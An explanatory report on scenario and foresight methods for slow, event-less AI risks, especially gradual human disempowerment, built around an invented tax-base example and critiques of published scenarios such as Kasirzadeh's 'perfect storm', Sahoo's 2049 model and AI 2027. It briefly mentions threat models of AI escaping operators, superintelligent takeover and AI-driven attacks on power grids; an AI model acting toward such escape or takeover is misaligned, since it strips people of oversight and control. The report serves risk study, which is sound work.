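# Scenario and foresight methods for slow-moving structural AI risks

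## Risks without an event, and why they are hard to study

Foresight is the systematic study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Its practitioners write scenarios (structured descriptions of one possible future, sometimes including the path to it), question panels of experts, model how trends reinforce each other, and test policies against hypothetical futures. Military planners and oil companies developed many of these methods after the Second World War, and governments later adopted them. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence.

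Many of the harms people fear from AI would happen at a definite moment, such as an attack on a power grid, a crash, or a system escaping its operators. But people might also lose influence over their economy, culture and government without any single event, through small steps over decades that are each harmless or even welcome. There are no earlier cases of this to count, so researchers rely more on scenarios and related methods than they do for floods or plane crashes. It is an open question whether these methods are reliable enough, since a well-told story about the future can persuade people without being a good guide to it.

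### Structural risk

Harms from AI are usually sorted into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, as when someone fabricates a video of a politician. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories draw attention to the last link in a causal chain, the culprit or the faulty machine, and away from the conditions that made the harm likely. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology shapes the environment and incentives people face when they make decisions, and at how existing incentives shape the technology. Structural risk is therefore harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse.

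The European railway system before the First World War is a historical example of structural risk. Its interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped turn a set of mostly defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A fatal crash in 2018 shows the opposite direction of influence, with incentives shaping the technology. An Uber test car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

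Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a counterfactual to distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse. If a change in one person's behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of harm, accident or misuse describes the case well. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural, much as the steepness of a slope explains an avalanche better than whatever set it off. The distinction is a matter of degree. A bolder engineer at Uber might have saved a life, but the next team would have worked under the same pressures. It is probably better to ask what part structure played in any harm than to treat structural risk as a third category.

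A structural cause can still have a dramatic effect. The First World War, for example, began on a particular date. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed AI example, in which AI makes nuclear deterrents insecure and tempts states to escalate early, would also end in an event. Risks that have a structural cause but don't end in an event are harder to study. This report calls them non-event risks, meaning that no date or single occurrence would settle whether they have come about.

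### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes the best-known argument that AI poses such a risk. Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces people in many small steps. The argument does not require a hostile machine or a sudden leap in capability.

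It starts from the claim that large institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting or taking their money elsewhere, and partly because the institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs staff, so both have to keep enough people healthy, schooled and more or less willing. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, but it works as one to some extent even where there are no elections. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions need people less, so the incentive to look after them weakens, and voting and consumer choice lose force as well. Where an institution already serves people badly, AI can also make things worse by pursuing the institution's existing targets more effectively.

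Losses of human influence in one domain then lead to losses in the others. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural shifts change how people buy and vote. People normally use their power in one domain to fix problems in another, for instance by voting for a government that will regulate an industry. That remedy fails if they are losing influence in all domains at once. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

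The argument that AI could weaken states' incentive to look after their citizens is strong if states do so mainly because they depend on citizens' work. If law, habit and conviction matter more, the effect could be small. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports the first explanation with rentier states, countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman whose governments live on oil income rather than their citizens' work. On this view, a state that lived on taxes on AI capital would likewise lose its incentive to meet citizens' needs. The analogy is useful, but the paper overstates it by describing most citizens of these countries as living in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, both high-income countries. The Gulf monarchies do illustrate that a state can provide comfort without giving citizens much say, which is closer to the concern.

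Disempowerment might begin before any AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes an intermediate stage in which people with AI assistants outcompete people without them. If the assistants shift the results away from the values people would have expressed working alone, economically and culturally important work will gradually reflect those values less, even though people are still named as its authors.

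Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this picture sociologically thin. Feedback only reinforces the risk, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas conflict and collective action ought to change the path. (He makes the same criticism of Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, in which moderate harms pile up until society breaks down.) A defender could answer that AI weakens the tools of opposition, such as strikes and tax revolts. But that reply works only late in the process. People still have those tools early on, so much depends on whether they use them while they are still effective.

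### An invented example: the tax-base case

The tax-base case is an invented example, and its numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. In year 0, taxes on labour supply 60% of a state's revenue. That share falls by 2 percentage points a year, to 40% after ten years and 20% after twenty, while taxes on AI profits fill the gap. Over the same period, officials hand more decisions to AI, which first drafts tax assessments, later rules on benefit claims, and eventually sets much of the budget. Elections continue as before, but citizens' leverage over the state weakens because a strike costs the treasury less each year and fewer officials remain who could explain a decision or refuse to carry it out.

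The tax-base case's starting point is a little high but plausible. In the European Union, labour taxes including social contributions made up 51.5% of tax revenue in 2024, with 26.8% from consumption and 21.6% from capital (European Commission, 2026). There is also some support for the direction of change. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) argue that machines able to do virtually all economically valuable work may gradually erode both labour income and human consumption as tax bases. They expect that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour, a possibility the tax-base case leaves out for simplicity.

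The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, calculates that labour's share of US income would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year to push tax revenue below its starting level, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. Over the past 73 years, labour's share fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year. The tax-base case concerns a share of revenue rather than income, but at a tenth of a point a year, the fall it describes would take four centuries. ITIF's objection counts against the speed of the change and against fears of an empty treasury. It doesn't count against the mechanism, because the invented state never runs short of money and only the source of that money changes. The example assumes that whoever supplies the money gains leverage, and that assumption needs more scrutiny than any of the percentages.

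### What makes such a risk hard to study

In the tax-base case, there is no date on which citizens lost control, and no agreed threshold that could stand in for one. Labour taxes fall to half of revenue in year 5, but half is just a round number, and year 12 looks much like year 11. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring civilisation to ruin, puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but any reading on that scale depends on value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A single number also hides how people share influence among themselves. Someone who looks only at living standards might see no loss, because people could stay numerous and prosperous throughout, with their formal authority intact. Permanent disempowerment requires not only a loss of influence but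 also that people have no realistic means of winning it back, which nobody in year 20 could observe.

Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there are no past cases of societies losing influence to AI. Because the cause is new, this absence is little evidence that the risk is low. The closest comparison is rentier states, which are funded mainly by revenue from resources such as oil rather than by taxes. But the Gulf monarchies never had a large wage-tax base to lose, so their history is a poor guide to the transition away from one.

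Causes are no easier to identify. In the invented state, a tax office buys software, a court clears its backlog, a manufacturer automates a plant, and voters reward the party that cut waiting times. Each step has good reasons behind it, and thousands of people and organizations share responsibility for the result. The cause is structural because reversing any one step would leave the curve about where it was.

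The change also affects the people who would have to notice it. Officials who rely on AI to summarise their own department's work learn only what the summaries contain, and citizens who have never known a person to decide a benefit claim may not miss human decisions. Jedlička points to an effect that could run the other way, because people act on their interpretation of a situation. Customers who believe a false rumour about a sound bank, for example, can ruin it by withdrawing their money. A widely believed warning about disempowerment might similarly set off resistance that prevents it. Analysts looking back would then struggle to tell whether the warning had worked or had been a false alarm.

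### Deep uncertainty

Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the usual risk calculations fail. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the driving forces relate, the probabilities of the key variables in that model, or how to value the outcomes. A roulette player faces uncertainty, but not deep uncertainty, because the player knows how the wheel works, the odds and the payoffs.

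The tax-base case has all three gaps. Political scientists could disagree about the model, specifically whether a government responds to the people who fund it or the people who elect it. Even if they agreed, nobody has the data to estimate the odds of a 2-point annual fall. Some people would also regard year 20, with ample public services and little need to work, as a success.

Lempert and colleagues argue that the long term holds so many plausible futures that any one story about it, or any small set of stories, is bound to be wrong, partly because the people who live in that future will make decisions that change it. They propose using computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and looking for policies that do reasonably well across a wide range of them. A story that fails as a prediction may still serve another purpose, so it matters what its writer wanted to find out.

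### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what their users need to know. Predictive scenarios are for users who ask what will happen. They include forecasts, such as labour-tax revenue in year 5, and what-if projections, such as revenue if the state adopts a new levy. Explorative scenarios are for users who ask what can happen. They follow either forces outside the user's control, such as how fast firms adopt AI, or the consequences of the user's own choices. Normative scenarios are for users who ask how someone could reach a specific target, and they differ by whether people can reach it within existing institutions or would need different ones. An analyst can apply the same reasoning to an outcome nobody wants, for example by starting from the loss of citizens' leverage and asking what would have to happen to cause it.

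People often confuse what could happen with what will happen. Someone who writes an explorative scenario claims only that it is plausible, meaning that it could come about given what people know, so a critic who calls it improbable has not refuted it. But a writer who switches from "could" to "will" halfway through has claimed more than the exercise supports.

People use different methods for different questions. To predict what will happen, they ask experts for estimates, sometimes over the repeated anonymous rounds of a Delphi study, or write forecasting questions with resolution rules fixed in advance. To explore what could happen, they write narrative scenarios, combine the possible states of a few variables in a morphological analysis, or draw diagrams of feedback loops, which can also produce what-if projections once equations and numbers are added. To ask how a given outcome could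 come about, they use backcasting, which starts from that outcome and works backwards. Planners working under deep uncertainty, when nobody can say which future will occur, start with what could happen, then ask what to do now. Government foresight reports often combine several of these methods.

Each of these methods will produce something from the tax-base case, whether a story, a grid, a diagram or a median estimate. But analysts who already believed in gradual disempowerment could finish with the same view, only better presented, and so could sceptics. To be more useful than that, a method has to change what its users can justifiably conclude, for example by ruling out a future they had thought possible or exposing a step they had skipped in the argument. What would show that a method does this when the risk may never produce an event that proves anyone right or wrong?

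## Narrative scenarios of gradual loss

A narrative scenario is a story that connects the present to a later state of the world. An author working forwards sets the starting conditions and names the drivers, which are forces that keep pushing in one direction, such as falling AI prices. The author then decides how the main actors respond, picks the turning points that change which paths are possible, and follows the result to an end-state.

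In the tax-base scenario, firms automate because AI does office and factory work for less than workers' wages. In year 8, public-sector unions strike over automated benefit rulings. The government waits them out, since payments continue without the strikers, and other unions conclude that striking is pointless. By year 20, political parties compete mainly for the approval of the companies that fund the state.

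The ending depends on the strike failing, but the starting conditions don't guarantee that it will. A reader absorbed in the plot may not notice.

### Taking a story apart

An analyst can expose such steps by rewriting the story as numbered causal claims and marking each one. "Observed" means that someone has already documented it. "Extrapolated" means that a documented trend would have to continue or grow. "Assumed" means that the story needs the claim but no trend supports it. Two analysts may mark a claim differently, but they can then see which claim they disagree about.

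Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with her accumulative account, in which a trigger eventually pushes a weakened society into irreversible collapse. She illustrates the accumulative account with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040.

| | Claim in the "perfect storm" | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes convincing fakes and personalised persuasion cheap | Observed |
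| 2 | Fakes become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible | Extrapolated |
| 3 | Mass surveillance spreads through democracies, and people censor themselves | Extrapolated from cases such as spyware in Greece and Poland |
| 4 | Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, with few new ones to replace them | Direction extrapolated, size assumed |
| 5 | The richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth, and companies resist the taxes a basic income would need | Assumed |
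| 6 | These harms aggravate each other faster than institutions can repair the damage | Assumed |
| 7 | An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once | Assumed |
| 8 | Markets crash, unrest spreads and regional conflicts grow into larger wars | Assumed at this scale |
| 9 | Civilisation cannot recover | Assumed |

Line 6 contains the mechanism. The lines before it describe separate problems, each of which a society might live with. Kasirzadeh supports line 6 with research on cascades, such as the failure of one power station spreading through a grid. That research shows that failures spread through engineered networks, but it is weaker evidence that they spread the same way between labour markets, elections and public trust. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and allows for local recoveries.

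The blackout, a dated event, turns the trend into irreversible loss between lines 7 and 9. Only lines 1 to 6 describe a risk that doesn't depend on an event, and Kasirzadeh doesn't argue that the trend they describe would be irreversible without the blackout. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly but poor evidence that they last, because most economies recovered within a few years.

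*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a loss that can happen without a blackout. It is set around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises before slow structural problems.

| | Claim in the 2049 account | Mark |
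|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information systems promote whatever provokes the strongest reaction | Observed in engagement-based ranking |
| 2 | Institutions move money and experts from prevention to visible crises | Extrapolated |
| 3 | Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, and hand more decisions to AI | Extrapolated |
| 4 | People lose the ability to challenge AI decisions because they rarely practise it | Extrapolated from research on skill loss |
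| 5 | Below some threshold, rebuilding that ability costs more than any institution will pay | Assumed |
| 6 | AI systems keep the values that people gave them around 2026, and nobody can change them | Assumed |
| 7 | People keep their votes and formal authority but never regain influence | Follows from 5 and 6 |

Here the trend becomes irreversible at line 5. Sahoo supports that line with a model in which C is the capacity of human institutions to contest AI recommendations:

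C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, from 0 to 1. U is 1 when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the erosion rate δ at 0.08 and the atrophy rate α at 0.09. If institutions delegate everything and never exercise their own judgment, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, leaving about 6% after 15 years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years.

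This equation contains only losses, so C can never rise. An institution that took back every decision and used its staff fully would only stop the decline. Sahoo reruns the model with slower and faster rates, which move the threshold to 40–50 years or 8–12 years, and concludes that the threshold isn't an artefact of the parameters. The threshold is still an artefact of including only losses in the equation. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, a result that the published equation cannot produce.

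The evidence from outside the model is no stronger. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The dollar amounts and percentages can't both be right, since they imply total federal spending of about $174 billion in 2007, when the government spent trillions. The 8% erosion rate rests partly on figures about UK prison privatisation attributed to a book published in 1989, three years before Britain's first privately run prison opened. Lines 3 and 4 still describe something worth measuring, but the mathematics adds no support for line 5.

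In both accounts, the marks change to "assumed" at about the point where the loss becomes permanent. Permanent loss is still possible, but the well-documented early steps in lines 1 to 4 lend it little support.

### Stories with dates and named actors

Kasirzadeh and Sahoo write mostly about systems and institutions, and hardly anyone in their accounts makes a particular decision. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead depicts particular decisions, in a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival as they race towards superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. After writing an ending in which the race continues, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They drew on about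 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from over 100 people.

Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, although 2027 was only their single most likely year for AGI and their median dates were later. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) kept the dated form but asked what should happen, and they call the scenario, Plan A, a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the first story and contributed to the second, explains the central rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story assumes that American leaders make only good choices, while other countries follow their own incentives and sometimes try to thwart the US.

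The case for so much detail is that it exposes errors that general language hides. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote both stories, recommends asking at every step what happens next and whether each actor has already done what best serves its interests. While drafting, the team wanted to have the US and China agree to a pause, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. It then added a crash programme to build that technology earlier in the story, which also changed its view of what governments should do first.

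The same questions are hard to answer in the tax-base case. In year 5, wage earners still supply half of the state's revenue and can see where the trend is going. Why don't they use that leverage to win a lasting guarantee? Why do AI companies accept rising taxes when they could threaten to leave? A writer who says only that "citizens gradually lose leverage" can skip both questions. Detail also helps critics ask specific questions, which is harder when an account's only actors are "institutions". For example, one reader of the *AI 2040* announcement asked why the US government never simply takes over the AI companies, given how popular that might be.

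Detail also has drawbacks, some of which the AI Futures Project acknowledges. A story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of or which details the ending depends on, and people can become attached to one path. Detailed stories also tend to neglect slow change. A writer who has to fill every period with something will turn to product launches, treaties and attacks, because a 2-point fall in the labour-tax share every year gives them nothing new to report. Naming decision-makers also implies that a different person would have changed the outcome, which by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual points more to an accident or misuse than to a structural risk. And the main action of *AI 2027* takes only a few years, which is too short for a civil service to lose the ability to govern.

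Plan A describes the conditions for gradual loss in detail but passes over the loss itself. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The state supports everyone with a dividend, which in Astral Codex Ten's account rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This is the tax-base case happening very fast, with a state that barely needs its citizens' labour. The gradual disempowerment argument raises the question of what would make such a state keep paying. In Plan A, trustworthy AI advisers help create the political will, and the scenario assumes that American leaders choose well. It therefore cannot test whether citizens could still make their leaders change course if they chose badly.

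### The missing social mechanisms

Jedlička's complaint that society offers no real opposition in gradual scenarios is the conclusion of a longer argument. His first premise is about method. He holds that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues project current trends forward while taking people's present attitudes for granted, so that technology remains the main force in the story. His second premise is historical. People decide whether to invent something and decide again whether to use it, and society shapes technology as much as technology shapes society. His third is that recurring social mechanisms have redirected earlier technologies and should be expected to do so again:

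- **Interpretation.** If the public blames AI for layoffs, the political effects can follow whatever the real cause was.
- **Mobilisation and countermobilisation.** English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People whose income depends on the AI industry could organise on the other side.
- **Path dependence and lock-in.** Early choices become costly to reverse, as with the railway gauge that Britain settled by law in 1846.
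- **Divergence between political systems.** The EU, the US and China regulate AI differently, which makes one uniform worldwide decline less likely.
- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people form bonds with AI companions, while others resist when they feel that a machine is limiting their freedom.

His last premise is that the gradual accounts omit these mechanisms or mention them only in passing. He concludes that a set of branching paths is more plausible than one smooth decline. The sharpest break might even come before superintelligence arrives, if people act on their expectation of it strongly enough to redirect its development. He calls this a "social singularity".

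The last premise is largely right about Kasirzadeh, although she does mention resistance. In her account it only makes matters worse, because citizens object to surveillance and governments respond with more of it. The criticism applies even more to Sahoo's equation, which has no term for opposition. Sahoo concedes that smooth equations cannot capture revolutions or sudden changes of regime.

Defenders have a good answer to the third premise because several of these mechanisms would speed up the loss. Lock-in makes delegation harder to undo, attachment makes people welcome it, and a bloc of voters who live off the AI industry would defend it. Adding the mechanisms widens the range of outcomes in both directions. The historical cases are also mixed, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path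 for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that some branches end in disempowerment.

His argument therefore works well against the claim that gradual loss will happen by default, but much less well against the claim that it could happen. He sometimes calls the gradual forecasts unlikely, but his mechanisms don't support a claim that strong because he doesn't specify when each one would be decisive.

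He also leaves it to others to turn the mechanisms into a procedure for writing scenarios. A writer could start with the numbered claims, asking after each one who loses by it and what those people could do before the next claim comes true. In the tax-base case, unions that see the trend early might strike in year 3, when labour taxes still supply 54% of revenue and officials still make the benefit rulings. The bad ending then follows only if people act too late or fail to act together, which is a narrower conclusion than the original story suggested and easier to argue about.

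### The society in the story

Critics also doubt that the scenarios' starting conditions describe the present. Kulveit and colleagues begin from the claim that societal systems are fairly well aligned with human preferences, and Sahoo writes that institutions have historically aimed to maximise human welfare. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. Other scholars dispute how to interpret this result.

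If Gilens and Page are roughly right, citizens in a state like the invented one would start year 0 with less leverage to lose, so AI would account for less of their weakness at the end. They would also have less power to prevent further losses. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument requires only some existing alignment for AI to threaten, and that they never called current institutions just. Sahoo's timetable is more vulnerable to this objection, because the number of years to the threshold depends on institutions' starting capacity.

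A writer can deal with this uncertainty by varying the society along with the technology. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, argue that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it arrives. They imagine physicists making the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s, amid the Depression and the rise of Hitler, instead of near the end of a world war. The same physics might then have led to a very different history. They propose writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for the setting it enters, then "injecting" the first into the second. In their example, software that finds links between research fields speeds up collaboration at a university that already rewards it, but changes little at one where departments keep to themselves.

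Climate researchers do something similar with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which combine stories about the world's development with modelled economic baselines. The think tank CFG cites them as a reminder to place AI futures within wider patterns of inequality and governing capacity.

In the tax-base case, the same 2-point annual fall could have different outcomes in different societies. A state with independent courts, strong unions and a legal right to a human decision might become a generous welfare state whose citizens still have a say. A government that already ignores its voters would lose one of its last reasons to consult them. But over twenty years AI would also change the courts and unions, so a social setting written in year 0 soon goes out of date. For slow risks, the writer would have to revise the setting after every period before introducing the next stage of AI.

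## Plausibility and probability

A writer who varies the society, the technology and the timing of resistance will soon have dozens of scenarios and must decide which deserve attention. Futures researchers commonly sort them into four groups. A possible future breaks no law of nature or logic. A plausible future could happen, given what people know about how technology and institutions behave. A probable future is more likely than not. A preferred future is one somebody wants.

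All probable futures are plausible and all plausible futures are possible, but it is hard to say where plausibility ends. In the tax-base case, it is possible that every government gives up AI in the same week. It is plausible, but not necessarily probable, that unions win a lasting guarantee in year 3, while a strike still hurts the treasury. Many people would prefer a future in which citizens work little and keep a real say, but their preference doesn't affect whether it could happen.

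### One very unlikely step

Suppose that in year 6 of the tax-base case, the legislature hands the budget to an AI system by a one-vote margin because three opponents missed the same train. The rest of the story follows sensibly, and nothing people know rules it out, so it seems to meet the definition of plausibility. But if a scenario can depend on a freak accident, a writer can reach any ending, and "plausible" means no more than "possible". Anyone who rejects the story because the missed train is too unlikely is judging probability.

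In 2003, the consultancy Global Business Network wrote a scenario of abrupt climate change for the Pentagon. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 review for the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, the climate in the scenario warmed rapidly until 2010 and then turned sharply colder, with Europe 6°F cooler by 2020. Food shortages, 400 million migrants and wars followed. The rest of the story was coherent if a reader accepted the climate changes. The consultants admitted that the speed of the change stretched plausibility but defended it as a worst case.

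The review argues that every scenario carries some claim about likelihood, because whoever writes one must think it likely enough to be worth the time. Plausibility is therefore best understood as a minimum probability. A plausible future might have a 2% chance or a 60% chance, but not a one-in-a-billion chance. The minimum can be lower when more is at stake, and safety regulators and defence planners routinely consider dangers they judge much less than 1% likely. People also describe futures as more or less plausible. *AI National Security Scenarios*, for example, urges governments to act on the most challenging futures partly because of their "increasing plausibility", which is hard to read as anything but a claim that they have become more likely.

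### The conjunction rule

A story can also be improbable even when every step is likely. By the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, since every future that contains both also contains each. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the probability that ten steps at 80% each all happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

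The steps in a good scenario are rarely independent, because each is supposed to help cause the next. The scenario's probability is therefore the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of about 50%. So the 11% figure doesn't apply to every ten-step story. But however closely the steps are connected, a story can't be more likely than its least likely step, and adding detail never raises its probability.

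Yet people often judge a more detailed description to be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 85% chose it. To check whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 others rate the two statements separately, where that reading makes little sense, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked students which statement they would bet on, 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

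Their test of professional forecasters is closer to scenario work. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they divided 115 participants into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Similarly, students put the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned over 1,000 people at 3.1%, and the chance of such a flood anywhere in North America, for any reason, at 2.2%.

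Tversky and Kahneman think people make this error because they judge probability partly by how well a description fits their picture of a person or situation, and how well one event explains another. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and that high conditional probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both happen. To test the role of causal links, they asked 115 students about a randomly chosen man, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the question instead asked about one man's age and a different man's heart attack, 29% made the error.

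The Istanbul result has a second explanation. Nobody there compared the two statements, so the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked. In that case the story gave them useful information, and the first group's estimate was too low. This can't explain the Linda result, because the same students saw both statements. Scenarios probably both remind readers of overlooked causes and make specific stories seem too likely. A story about a failed strike can reasonably raise a reader's estimate that citizens will lose leverage, but it can't justify rating the story itself as more likely than the loss of leverage.

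One precaution is to estimate the probability of the end-state separately from the story. Another is to ask for counts instead of percentages. In a version of the health question that asked for percentages, 65% of students made the error, but only 25% did when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. A scenario team could similarly imagine 100 states like the invented one and ask in how many of them citizens would lose their leverage by year 20, and in how many of those a strike in year 8 would have failed first. The improvement might be smaller, because a hundred imaginary states are harder to picture than a hundred men.

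### Many routes to the same end-state

The conjunction rule makes each individual story unlikely, but an outcome that many stories share can still be fairly likely. Citizens in the tax-base case could lose leverage because strikes fail, because AI companies threaten to leave, because courts defer to automated rulings, or because political parties come to depend on AI firms' money. Suppose there are twelve such routes, each with an independent 5% chance. The probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

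Tversky and Kahneman warned that using scenarios to judge probability leads people to underrate outcomes that can happen in many different ways, each unlikely on its own. A plan succeeding through a series of likely steps makes a better story than the plan failing in any of a dozen unlikely ways, even when success and failure are equally probable. This matters for gradual disempowerment, which has no single canonical path, so refuting one story about it rules out only one route.

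But the arithmetic is easy to misuse. The twelve routes may all depend on AI becoming cheaper than people at most work. If that has a 50% chance, and each route has a 10% chance once it happens, then each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one happening falls from 46% to 36% and could never exceed 50%. Some routes may be the same scenario with different actors. Citizens also have many ways to keep their leverage, including the forms of resistance that Jedlička lists. People looking for ways citizens could lose it will list more of those, so the length of a list is weak evidence about the odds.

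*Global-Change Scenarios* offers a way to connect stories to types of outcome. A richly detailed scenario, taken literally, has almost no chance of happening. But its probability can be substantial if it stands for a "thick slice" of futures that resemble it more than they resemble the other scenarios in the set. The strike in year 8 would then stand for any organised resistance that comes too late, and the missed train for any accident that tips a close vote. However, nobody has defined exactly where one slice ends and the next begins.

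### The dispute in climate research

Climate researchers have been arguing for decades about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" and refused to say how likely any of them was. Its organisers called six highlighted scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant they were equally likely. Emissions for 2100 were almost six times as high in one of the six as in another.

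In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to publishing scenarios without probabilities. According to the IPCC (2007), he argued that policymakers will assign probabilities whatever the experts do, and will do it worse because they lack the established techniques for controlling bias. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many researchers later did this, by counting the scenarios or treating the whole range as equally likely. Users given a low, middle and high scenario also tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, so many developers prefer to publish an even number. Supporters of probabilities add that experts who know little can give a wide range, and that withholding their judgment deprives users of information they need.

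Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, disagreed, arguing that under deep uncertainty experts' probabilities may misrepresent what people don't know. Emissions depend on what governments do, including how they respond to the scenarios. Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues developed the case in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), arguing that policymakers tend to take any probability distribution as a true picture of the odds and to find the ones that fit their values most credible. Planning around a consensus distribution could then leave a society prepared for too few futures. They proposed starting with a policy instead, finding the futures in which it does badly, and asking how likely those futures would have to be to justify abandoning it. This approach still uses a few probabilities, but only where they would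 change a decision.

*Global-Change Scenarios* concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario can be reduced to one quantity, such as emissions, and weakest for complex stories. That seems right, and it explains why the dispute was so hard to settle. The IPCC's authors had begun with stories, but most users used only the emissions figures. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, later gathered experts' subjective judgments of such scenarios, which is roughly what Schneider had wanted.

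The argument returned over RCP8.5, a later, very-high-emissions pathway that researchers and journalists often presented as the world's default course. In 2026 the team preparing scenarios for the next IPCC assessment wrote that emissions in RCP8.5 and its successor "have become implausible", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. The team cited cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, calculates that the new highest scenario has less than half the CO₂ of RCP8.5. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*.

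Many people took the change as an admission of error. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster quote the US president's claim that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. GB News ran a similar headline, *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable*, but the article also quoted Hausfather and Peters's 2020 statement that RCP8.5 "was intended to explore an unlikely high-risk future".

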